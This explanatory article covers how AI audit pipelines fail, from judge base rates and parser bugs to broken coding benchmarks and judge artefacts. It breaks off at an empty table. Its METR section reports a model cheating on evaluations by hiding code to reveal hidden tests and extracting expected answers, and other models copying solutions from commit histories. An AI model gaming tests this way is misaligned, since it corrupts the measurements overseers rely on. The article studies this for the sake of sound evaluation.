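# How tools for auditing AI models go wrong, and the controls that catch the errors

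## What an auditing tool measures and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system against criteria set in advance. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives roughly this definition and includes risk assessments before release, ongoing monitoring and compliance tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for an examination of a whole organisation, including its technology, records and claims. It distinguishes verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures some property of a model or the company behind it.

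An Illinois act of July 2026 requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In September, California set rules on who may conduct AI audits, but according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the state does not require any developer to commission one. Both laws concern compliance and internal controls, so tests of a model can supply only part of an auditor's evidence.

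Auditors rely heavily on tools. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 35 practitioners and a catalogue of 390 tools. It reports that practitioners often adapted existing tools or built their own from scratch. The catalogue closed in September 2023 and included checklists and statements of principle as well as software. In what follows, "auditing tool" means only software, classifiers or agents that turn a model's behaviour or internals into evidence about the model.

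### From prompt to verdict

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot gives harmful answers to no more than 2% of requests, and an auditor wants to check. The auditor sends the chatbot, which is the target model of the audit, a set of test inputs. There might be 10,000 prompts, some of which try to talk the chatbot into helping with something dangerous. Code then extracts the answer from each response, dropping formatting and any reasoning that comes before it. A judge, which may be a small classifier or another language model, labels each answer as harmful or harmless. Finally, a script calculates the percentage of answers labeled harmful and compares it with 2%. Together, these steps make up the audit pipeline.

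The verdict depends on every step in the audit. If the prompts read like an exam, the chatbot may behave better than it does with real users. If the extraction code cuts each answer off after 200 words, the judge doesn't see the rest. Either fault can change the reported rate without any change in how harmful the chatbot is.

The main families of auditing tools work at different points along the chain. A perturbation test edits the wording, format or content of a test item and checks whether the result changes only when it should. A judge labels the target model's outputs. A contamination test estimates whether a model's training data contained a given text, such as the test's questions. A reader of internals looks for evidence inside the network instead of in its answers. One example is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. An auditing agent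 is a language model that runs much of the pipeline itself.

Petri, an open-source tool that the AI developer Anthropic launched in October 2025, uses AI models for two of the three auditing stages that Anthropic describes. A person first writes seed instructions. An auditor model then converses with the target, inventing tools and their results and rolling the conversation back as needed. Finally, a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment (its tests for tendencies such as deception) of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) points out that an auditor model has to construct a plausible environment from nothing, and the result can be contrived, inconsistent or full of hints that the situation is a test. The paper's remedy is to start the audit from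 a transcript of a real coding session.

### A measurement of a measurement

The developer's 2% is itself a measurement, presumably from the developer's own tests, and the audit exists to check it. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) calls this kind of check a second-order measurement and argues that defects in it pose a distinct danger. The paper discusses audits of benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), but the same reasoning applies to audits of models. A bug in the audit leaves the chatbot itself unchanged but disables the safeguard meant to catch the chatbot's faults. Readers of the audit report can't easily notice the bug, because they rely on the numbers it produced to decide whether to trust the chatbot. Li and colleagues found five classes of such failure in their own audit code.

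### False alarms, false clean results and the base rate

An auditing tool can report a problem where there is none, which is a false alarm (a false positive), or report no problem where there is one, which is a false clean result (a false negative). Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of real problems that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it passes.

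Sensitivity and specificity describe how a tool performs on cases whose true status is already known. The reader of an audit sees only that a case was flagged and has to judge whether the problem is real. The relevant figure is therefore precision, the share of flagged cases that really are problems. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that have the problem, as well as on sensitivity and specificity.

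Suppose 1% of the chatbot's 10,000 answers are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which most people would consider decent.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 585 answers, of which 90 are harmful, so its precision is 15.4%. It misses 10 other harmful answers. The 495 false alarms about single answers inflate the audit's reported harmful-answer rate to 5.85%, when the true rate is 1%. The audit therefore raises a false alarm about the chatbot as a whole, wrongly concluding that the developer's claim of 2% is false.

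Writing θ for the base rate, the expected result is

reported rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

which here gives 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585. Nearly all of that comes from the second term, and the second term barely responds to anything the developer does. Halve the number of harmful answers and the reported rate slips from 5.85% to about 5.4%. Remove them altogether and it is still 5%. Better sensitivity would not help much either: a judge that caught all 100 harmful answers would have a precision of 16.8%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99.5%, on the other hand, would lift precision to about 65%.

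The same judge would do much better on a chatbot that gave harmful answers more often. If 30% of the answers were harmful, its precision would be 88.5% and its reported rate would be 30.5%, which is nearly right. With these error rates, the false alarms and misses cancel out when exactly a third of the answers are harmful. Above that, the reported rate is too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same pattern for judged accuracy scores and shows how to correct the raw figure using a set of human-labelled answers.

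Real judges have error rates of this size and worse. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with the majority label of human annotators on 596 completions. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training.) The one purpose-built classifier had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835. The published figures imply that about 270 of the 596 completions were harmful, a base rate of 45%, and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 52 of the 326 harmless ones. With those error rates and the running case's base rate of 1%, it would raise nearly 1,600 false alarms to catch 97 harmful answers, a precision of around 6%. The actual precision would probably be higher, since harmless completions in a jailbreak test are likely to be harder to tell from harmful ones than everyday chatbot answers are. Still, precision measured on a test set that is almost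 half harmful is a poor guide to precision on a chatbot that is seldom harmful.

The other three judges were general-purpose language models, and they erred in the opposite direction, with recall between 0.06 and 0.65. The weakest, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was usually right when it flagged a completion (precision 0.889), but it flagged only about 18 of the 596, or 3%, when 45% were harmful. If this judge were used in the running case and the chatbot gave harmful answers 10% of the time, the audit would report a rate of about 1.1%, and the developer's claim of 2% would pass.

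False clean results are also harder to find afterwards. An auditor can read all 585 flagged answers and discard the 495 that were flagged by mistake. The 10 missed answers are among the 9,415 that the judge passed, and a random sample of 500 would more likely than not contain none of them.

Which error an audit should guard against more is partly a legal question. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test in which the starting hypothesis is a legal presumption, such as that the developer complies, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn it. The auditor's choice of threshold then determines how often audits wrongly find against a developer or wrongly clear one. This framing is helpful, but an ordinary test accounts only for chance variation in which answers the auditor collected. Run on 585 flags out of 10,000, it would reject the developer's true claim with very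 high confidence because it doesn't account for the judge's errors.

### Artefacts and silent failures

The 5.85% is an artefact, meaning a result that comes from the tool, the data or the scoring rather than from the property the audit is meant to measure. Random noise also causes errors, but they fall on both sides of the true value and shrink as the sample grows. In the running case, sampling noise is about half a percentage point either way, if the answers are independent. With 100,000 prompts it would fall to about 0.15 points, but the interval would still be centred around 5.85%, so the extra data would only make the artefact look more certain.

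Errors that share a cause and a direction usually indicate an artefact. *Logical AI OS* (2026), a paper on software that holds language models to their instructions, includes an audit of its own automatic checker. The sample contained 94 "violated" verdicts on instructions about the structure of an answer, such as the number of items in a list. The first of two AI reviewers judged that 49 of these were measurement errors, 15 rested on a misreading of the instruction, and 30 were right. The measurement errors recurred because the checker did not recognise some numbered lists as lists, or a first line as a title. The review found no measurement errors in a sample of 60 "kept" verdicts, whereas random errors would have been spread more evenly between the two kinds of verdict.

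*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes a similar problem with a judge that checks database queries written by a language model. In a calibration set of 234 cases, the judge had wrongly marked 148 (63%) as unfaithful to the user's request. The set was stratified, so that percentage is not the judge's error rate in ordinary use. A keyword search sorted 78% of the wrong flags into six recurring kinds of complaint, such as that a query lacked a limit on the number of rows. The exact categories are uncertain, because a second model that relabelled the cases agreed with them only weakly. Still, wrong flags that repeat the same few complaints look more like a fault in the judge than random error.

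Errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. A loud failure is obvious because the script crashes or the report gives an impossible figure, such as a harmful-answer rate of 140%. A silent failure can't be detected from the reported numbers. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) documents a small silent failure in recorded runs of AI agents. On 25 of 840 chemistry runs, a Llama model left out the line that the parser reads for the answer, but 17 of those runs stated the correct value in ordinary prose. Counting the missing lines as wrong answers would lower the model's score by about two percentage points, and the final score would not reveal the error. The same paper lists runs that hit a step limit or a server fault and were recorded as ordinary failures.

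In a test for harmful answers, a gap like this would favour the chatbot. An empty string is harmless, so the test would count every answer the extraction code loses as a good one.

### Controls

An experimental control is a comparison that shows what a tool reports when the auditor already knows the right answer. If the auditor in the running case had given the judge 10,000 answers that people had read and found harmless, the judge would have flagged about 500 of them, and nobody would have accepted 5.85% as the true rate.

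That comparison is a clean control, a case known to be free of the problem, and it measures false alarms. A planted control is a case where the auditor added the problem on purpose, and it measures what the tool misses. If the auditor slipped 200 harmful answers in among the rest, the judge in the example would flag about 180 and miss about 20. An auditor needs both controls, because a judge can pass every clean control by flagging nothing and catch every planted case by flagging everything.

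A baseline is the score reached by a simpler method, or by one without access to the information the tool is supposed to use. On the 596 jailbreak completions, a "judge" that called everything harmless would have been right about 55% of the time, compared with 57% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A reproducibility check repeats the audit to see whether the verdict holds, using the same settings, deliberately different settings, or different people to run it. Petri 3.0, released in May 2026 as the project moved to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, makes one version of this check easier. It separates the auditor model from the target so that researchers can adjust each independently, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Cross-axis validation tests a finding against several lines of evidence that do not share the same likely error, so a second judge built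 on the same language model as the first would not count.

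## Errors in the code between the model and the verdict

Most of an audit pipeline is ordinary code that loads the test, edits the items, builds the prompts, reads the replies and adds up the scores. A mistake at any of these steps can still produce a normal-looking final number. Li and colleagues describe seven such mistakes in their own code, which make up the five classes of failure mentioned earlier. Six had been there from the start, and the researchers introduced the seventh while fixing another.

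### The ratio at the centre of the self-audit

Li and colleagues tested whether well-known safety benchmarks respond to what they are meant to measure. They ran two open-weight models of about seven billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on five benchmarks, which gives ten model-benchmark pairs, or cells. Each cell had 200 items, and the main results used one prompt template and one random seed. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, while BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social stereotypes. In ToxiGen, the model labels statements about groups of people as toxic or not. XSTest pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that look similar, to test whether the model refuses only the unsafe ones.

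Each item then went through three kinds of edit. Format edits change things like capitals, spacing, option labels or the order of the options. Semantic edits paraphrase the item. Neither should matter much. Attribute edits change what the benchmark is about, for instance by turning a toxic statement into a harmless one or swapping one demographic group for another. If a benchmark measures what it claims to, attribute edits should usually affect the results more than surface edits do, and Li and colleagues express this as a ratio:

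ratio = |Δ attribute| ÷ max(|Δ format|, |Δ semantic|, 0.01)

Each Δ is the change in score under one kind of edit, and the 0.01 prevents division by zero. Some published values of Δ reach 1.000 for a model that started at 0.485. A difference between two averages could not be that large, so Δ is presumably the share of results that changed in either direction. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, the final run gave 0.077 for format edits, 0.000 for semantic edits and 1.000 for attribute edits, for a ratio of 13.04 (calculated before the 0.077 was rounded). The researchers first called the ratio the "construct sensitivity ratio", but renamed it the "contrast selectivity ratio" after dropping the human review that would have justified the stronger name.

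The ratio is most vulnerable to errors in its denominator, which measures the effect of surface edits. Any bug that hides this effect makes the ratio larger, and a good benchmark would also produce a large ratio.

### Edits that never arrived

One of the format edits was meant to change how the answer options were labelled. It wrote the new label style into a field that the prompt-building code never read, so the model received the original question and gave the original answer. The measured change was therefore zero, the same result a model that is robust to formatting would produce.

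Li and colleagues fixed this in one prompt builder, but a separate scoring file had its own builder with the old labels still hard-coded. Their check for silent no-ops (edits that change nothing) compared prompts from the first builder and found rates of only 0.2% on TruthfulQA and 1.8% on BBQ. When they ran the same check on the prompts the scorer actually used, the rate was 100% on both benchmarks. On CrowS-Pairs it rose from 11% to 83%, because the scorer there reads the answer choices, while five of the six editing methods change the question.

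Suppose a model's results change on 8% of items under format edits, 2% under semantic edits and 24% under attribute edits. Dividing the attribute rate by the larger of the other two gives a ratio of 3. If the format edits never reach the model, the denominator falls to 2% and the ratio rises to 12. An auditor who rewords harmful requests to test whether a chatbot's refusals hold up faces the same risk, since the refusals will look perfectly stable if the rewordings never reach the chatbot.

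Auditors can catch such errors by saving the exact text that reaches the model and reading some of it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which examines how test conditions affect measured safety, describes one such error with BBQ, whose data files store the answer choices in a separate field from the question. The researchers noticed it only when they read the exact prompts and compared how many usable answers remained after parsing.

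### Answers the parser could not read

In the first version of Li and colleagues' pipeline, a regular expression (a text-matching pattern) searched each free-form reply for the chosen option. On TruthfulQA it found an option in only 44% of Qwen's replies, and the code marked the other 56% wrong. Format edits also changed the style of the replies, which changed how many the expression could match.

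Suppose a model is right 60% of the time whatever the prompt format, and the parser misses right and wrong answers equally often. If the parser can read 44% of the replies and the rest count as wrong, the reported accuracy is 26.4%. If a reformatted prompt raises the readable share to 65%, the reported accuracy rises to 39%. The audit then reports a formatting effect of 12.6 percentage points, even though the model's actual accuracy hasn't changed.

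Parsing failure rates also vary widely between models, which distorts comparisons. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, on TruthfulQA, a regular expression failed to find an answer in 66.3% of replies from the smallest EuroLLM model and 0.0% from the two larger ones. For Llama-3, the rate was 16.9% at three billion parameters and 2.3% at eight billion. Counting unparsed replies as wrong would overstate how much models improve with size.

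An unreadable reply can lower or raise a model's score, depending on how the code handles it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found cases of both. On one benchmark, the script limited GPT-5.4 to five tokens of output, but the service required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the reported score of 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, the score was 81.4%. On another benchmark, the code dropped unreadable replies from the total instead of counting them as wrong. Gemma-4 produced two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct, and got 100%. Counted over all 1,000 questions, its score is 0.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of Gemma-4's ability, since it scored 70.9% once the researchers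 had standardised the pipeline.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system for improving judge prompts in which an automatic rewrite replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The parser couldn't read the resulting judge's output and silently defaulted to a score of 3 on every dimension, and the broken prompt won. *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) reports that a mismatch between two parts of a test harness caused every script failure to be recorded as a success.

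A parser can also extract an answer the model didn't give. One script in *Safety Under Scaffolding* accepted any capital letter standing alone as an answer, which would include the pronoun "I". This produced errors of 32 to 41 percentage points, enough to distort the ranking of the systems under test. The main pipeline avoided these errors because it accepted only letters that were options on the test.

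These cases are extreme. Berriche and colleagues found gaps of up to 79.7 points between ways of extracting an answer, but the median across the eight affected models was 1.3 points. Most parsers work with most models. An audit of one model can't rely on the median, though, and auditors can easily report the share of replies the parser couldn't read.

Li and colleagues fixed their parsing problem by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to each option instead of parsing its output. Every item now yields an answer, but the score may measure something slightly different from what users see. Berriche and colleagues report that on one cybersecurity benchmark, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by option probabilities and 45.7% by generated text, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. They don't consider either method better in general.

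### Scores with the wrong meaning

Each item in CrowS-Pairs is a pair of sentences, one more stereotyping than the other. The first version of Li and colleagues' pipeline treated the pair as a multiple-choice question and recorded the more stereotyping sentence as the correct answer. Mistral scored 0.99, which means it chose the stereotype nearly every time. A reader who didn't know how the answers were marked would take the score as a sign of excellent fairness.

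Li and colleagues call this maximal stereotypical preference, which may overstate Mistral's bias. The stereotyping sentence was apparently always the first option, so a model that favoured first options would also score 0.99. The repaired scorer instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences, and it gave Mistral 0.67, where 0.5 would mean no preference.

Option order mattered on TruthfulQA. The pipeline used a version of the test with several correct answers per question, and the loader listed all of them first. An early run gave Qwen a perfect score of 1.000. Li and colleagues switched to the version with one correct answer and shuffled the options, and Qwen scored 0.485 in the final run. A perfect score from a small model is suspicious, but a weaker preference for the first option would be harder to spot. A model that picks the first of four options 70% of the time,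 regardless of the question, would score 70% if the correct answer always came first and 25% after shuffling.

The researchers introduced the ToxiGen bug themselves. Their new scorer compared the probabilities that the model's reply would begin with the token for "toxic" or the token for "non-toxic", but the code only looked at the 50 most probable tokens. On most items neither label was among them, so the scorer assigned both zero probability and defaulted to the more common class. Since it did this for both original and edited items, format and semantic edits had an effect of exactly zero. Attribute edits still changed the score by 0.2, because they change which label is correct.

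The formula then gives a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 20. After the fix, the ToxiGen ratios were 8.17 for Qwen and 11.22 for Mistral, so the scorer whose output depended little on the model would have given the more impressive result. Li and colleagues caught the bug only by looking at the log-probabilities for each cell.

### Unpaired resampling and a ratio that suits only some tests

The error bars were wrong too. The pipeline estimated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of the items, but it drew the originals and the edited versions separately. This broke the pairing between each item and its edit, which the comparison depends on. For a Llama model that the researchers later dropped, the resulting 95% interval was 26.4 wide around a ratio of about 9.5. They had removed the old resampling code by the final run, so there is no before-and-after comparison on the same data, and this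 class of error has the least evidence of the five.

The remaining failure is a limit of the metric, which no repair to the scorer would fix. On BBQ, attribute edits swap one demographic group for another, and Qwen's results didn't change at all, for a ratio of 0. On a test where answers ought to change, such as ToxiGen, that would suggest a broken benchmark. But BBQ measures bias, and a fair model should give the same answer whichever group the question mentions. The ratio therefore can't show whether the benchmark is broken or the model is perfectly fair.

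Another possible explanation is that Qwen picked the same letter every time. A model that did this would score roughly a third and wouldn't react to a change of group. Qwen scored 0.34 on BBQ, about what guessing among three options would give.

### The six-point gate

Li and colleagues turned these lessons into six checks that a result should pass before anyone uses it as evidence.

| Check | Condition | Status in the self-audit |
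|---|---|---|
| 1. Faithful scoring path | Fewer than 20% of edits leave the scored prompt unchanged, and any text-matching parser reads at least 95% of replies | Partly implemented |
| 2. Score above baseline | The score before edits beats a trivial strategy, such as guessing, by at least two standard errors | Implemented |
| 3. Usable denominator | Format or semantic edits change the score by at least 0.02 | Implemented |
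| 4. Paired uncertainty | Resampling keeps each item together with its edits | Implemented |
| 5. Type of benchmark | The audit states whether answers should change, stay put or do some of each | Proposed |
| 6. Tested repairs | After every fix, someone inspects the scorer's output for each cell and adds a test that fails on the old bug | Proposed |

Each cell then takes its status from the first of these conditions that applies. A cell is ineligible if the researchers can't show that the edits reach the scored text. It fails if it misses check 2, 3 or 4. It is "scorer-unvalidated" if nobody has validated the scorer, and ineligible if the ratio doesn't suit the benchmark. Any other cell is exploratory while checks 5 and 6 are only proposals, and could become confirmatory once those checks are in force.

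| Benchmark | Model | Score before edits | Ratio | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Qwen | 0.485 | 13.04 | Exploratory |
| TruthfulQA | Mistral | 0.520 | 8.33 | Exploratory |
| BBQ | Qwen | 0.340 | 0.00 | Failed check 2 |
| BBQ | Mistral | 0.425 | 0.34 | Ineligible (ratio doesn't suit the test) |
| CrowS-Pairs | Qwen | 0.655 | 1.42 | Ineligible (edits miss the scorer) |
| CrowS-Pairs | Mistral | 0.670 | 1.40 | Ineligible (edits miss the scorer) |
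| ToxiGen | Qwen | 0.785 | 8.17 | Scorer-unvalidated |
| ToxiGen | Mistral | 0.765 | 11.22 | Scorer-unvalidated |
| XSTest | Qwen | 0.620 | 5.83 | Scorer-unvalidated |
| XSTest | Mistral | 0.565 | 84.86 | Failed checks 2 and 3 |

Three cells are ineligible, three have unvalidated scorers, two failed and two are exploratory. No cell could have been rated confirmatory, whatever its data, because checks 5 and 6 were only proposals and the procedure stopped at "exploratory" without them. The lack of confirmatory cells is therefore not evidence about the quality of the five benchmarks, as Li and colleagues stress. The two TruthfulQA cells passed every check in force and had 95% intervals wholly above 1, so they would move up if the remaining checks came into force and the cells passed them.

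The gate is useful for the most striking number in the table, Mistral's 84.86 on XSTest. That ratio has a denominator of about 0.0117, or 7 changed results out of 600. With 14 changed results, the ratio would have been about 42. Mistral also scored 0.565 before any edits on a test where guessing gives 0.5, so it isn't clear that the test was measuring much.

The gate provides less assurance about the two cells with the best results. On TruthfulQA, attribute edits changed exactly 100% of results for both models, and semantic edits changed exactly 0% for Qwen. The models may behave this way, but exact zeros were also the symptom of the ToxiGen bug, and Li and colleagues warn that an uncaught scoring artefact could produce a large attribute effect. Even confirmatory status would show only that attribute edits have a larger effect than surface edits, and the effect could still be in the wrong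 direction.

### The error log

Seven of the ten cells changed verdict between the first version of the pipeline and the repaired one. A paper that printed only the final table would hide this, and its readers couldn't tell a pipeline that someone had debugged from one that nobody had checked. Li and colleagues therefore want auditors to publish a log with eight fields for every error:

1. an identifier and the class of failure
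2. the date of discovery and the inspection or test that exposed the error
3. every cell it affected
4. the symptom as it appeared in the reported numbers
5. whether the error was there from the start or arrived with a repair
6. the fix, and a test that fails on the old code
7. the headline figure for each affected cell before and after the fix
8. whether the error is fixed, disclosed but unfixed, or out of scope, with the reason

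They consider an entry without field 4 or field 7 unauditable, because readers can't see what the wrong number was or how far it moved. Their own published log doesn't meet this standard, because it condenses fields 2, 3, 4 and 7 to save space and leaves the full entries to a separate release of code and data. They do disclose problems that remain unfixed. For example, a scorer that compares only first tokens can't distinguish "(A)" from "(B)" when both start with the same token.

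### How far one case study goes

Two small models, five benchmarks and one codebase can't show how common these failures are. Some look like beginner's mistakes. For instance, a team that used the official scoring method for CrowS-Pairs would not have seen the 0.99. Li and colleagues claim only that such failures can happen, and they present their five classes as a starting list.

Other teams have run into several of the same problems. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, checked their own audit of a vision-language benchmark against the same five kinds of failure. In security-log analysis, *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) documents a 76-point accuracy gap that came from the parser. Berriche and colleagues offer the broadest evidence, with 15 recurring failure modes and at least two on every benchmark they examined. After they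 standardised the pipelines, nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. Berriche and colleagues chose cybersecurity partly because errors are unusually easy to see there, so the rates may not carry over to other fields. Overall, the evidence is strong for parsers and scoring rules, but much weaker for unpaired resampling and for ratios that don't suit the test.

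The researchers audited their own work. They had access to every intermediate output, which an outsider often lacks, and they reported errors that they could have fixed quietly. But people tend to look for the bugs they can imagine, and a paper about failure modes is unusual in that finding more bugs makes the result better. Having an independent team run the same code would be more informative than further self-inspection.

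The thresholds are judgement calls, as Li and colleagues admit. With 200 items, two standard errors on a score near 0.5 come to about 0.07, so a minimum denominator of 0.02 is lenient. Every cell kept its status when they tried minimums of 0.01 and 0.05 and stricter limits on no-ops. A minimum of 0.1 would have failed Qwen on TruthfulQA, one of the two exploratory cells. The ten statuses are fairly stable, but mostly because the alternatives tested were close to the original thresholds.

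### Coding tests that reject correct answers

The bugs described so far made code behave in ways its programmers didn't intend. A scorer can also work as intended but apply a bad rule.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from real open-source projects. The model gets the code and a description of the problem, and writes a fix. The fix counts if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's engineers cleaned up the set in 2024, with three experts reviewing each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

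The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that aren't in the description. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that aren't in the description. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a code change that repaired three faults. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

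OpenAI picked problems that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one of them its reasoning drew on knowledge of the project's later release notes. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect more memory of the projects instead of more skill.

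The selection also limits which errors the audit could find. Problems that a model keeps failing are a good place to look for tests that reject correct work, but tests that accept incorrect work produce passes, which OpenAI wasn't examining.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. This time the reviewers also looked for tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the most common flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents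 did so in 4.1%. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the number of broken tasks it missed is unknown.

The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If the agents' count is right, only 531 tasks were sound, so such a model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If the engineers' count is right, it must have passed at least 105. Thin tests explain some of this, and copying may explain more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The benchmark therefore rejected correct fixes and accepted incomplete or copied ones, and these errors partly cancelled out in the overall score.

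OpenAI isn't neutral, since its own models compete on these tests. But its first report includes examples with the code, which other engineers can check.

### Three time horizons for one model

A scoring rule can also determine a result when the tests work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do it. In June 2026, METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same data.

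| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup.

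In ten runs on tasks that take a person about 20 hours, a model might solve four, fail two and cheat on four. Its success rate would be 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 67% if the auditor excludes the runs with cheating. The 50% horizon is probably below 20 hours under the first rule and above 20 hours under the other two. A few disputed runs can shift the estimate substantially because few tests of that length exist.

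None of the rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure treats a model that could have solved the task honestly like one that couldn't. Counting it as success gives credit for breaking the test. Leaving the runs out left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Both this estimate and the 11.3 hours depend on how well METR detects cheating, since undetected cheating counts as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

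METR published all three figures but said it considers none of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on scores from other benchmarks that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, and advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

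## Judges that respond to surface features

A judge can receive a complete, correctly parsed answer and still label it for the wrong reason. A classifier artefact is a feature of the text that has nothing to do with harm but changes the judge's label. Some artefacts cause false alarms. According to *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025), safety filters flagged harmless historical and medical text because it contained terms such as "bomb", "commit suicide" or "Nazi party". Artefacts can also make a judge miss harm. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a request, so a judge may label a harmful answer safe because it contains an apology.

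A judge that relies on a surface feature can still do well on a test. Suppose a crude judge flags every answer that doesn't open with an apology. The auditor tests it on 100 harmful answers, none of which open with an apology, and 100 harmless ones, of which 80 do. It labels 180 of the 200 correctly, or 90%. But the same judge would miss every harmful answer from a chatbot that apologises before helping with a dangerous request, and would wrongly flag every refusal from a chatbot that refuses without apologising.

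### The argument from a validation set

The usual argument for trusting a judge's figures runs as follows:

1. The judge agrees with human labels on a validation set.
2. The answers in the audit resemble the validation set.
3. Therefore, the harmful-answer rate that the judge reports for the audit is right.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if both premises are true. The judge in the running case is right about 95% of the time, yet it gives a rate of 5.85% when the true rate is 1%. An auditor can correct for this, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates in the audit as it did on the validation set. This assumes that the audit resembles the validation set, which is often false in jailbreak tests. The audit may involve a different chatbot, a new kind of attack or other topics, and each of these changes how the answers read.

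One example is the HarmBench classifier, the purpose-built judge from the comparison on 596 completions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* reports that it was 90.1% accurate on those completions, which were its own validation set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested the same classifier on answers to undisguised harmful requests. Random guessing would have scored 50%, and the classifier scored 45% on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on answers from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

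### What an added apology does

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, inserted artefacts on purpose and measured how far the verdicts moved. They used 2,303 pairs of chatbot answers to 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Eleven language models from five families served as judges. Each judge saw two answers and had to say which was safer or call a tie. The five artefacts were:

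- **Apology:** a sentence of apology and refusal before an otherwise unchanged answer
- **Authority:** an invented source that appears to support the answer
- **Halo:** a friendly closing offer to help with something else
- **Verbosity:** a longer paraphrase with the same meaning
- **Position:** a swap in the order of the two answers

In one test, the judge compared an answer with a copy that had the artefact added. The correct verdict is a tie, and the score is the share of pairs the altered copy won minus the share it lost. In a more realistic test, the judge compared answers from two chatbots, and the researchers added the artefact to every answer from one of them. The score is the change in that chatbot's win rate, in percentage points. For position, a positive number means the judge favoured whichever answer came first.

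| Judge | Apology, answer against its own copy | Apology, two chatbots | Position, two chatbots | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
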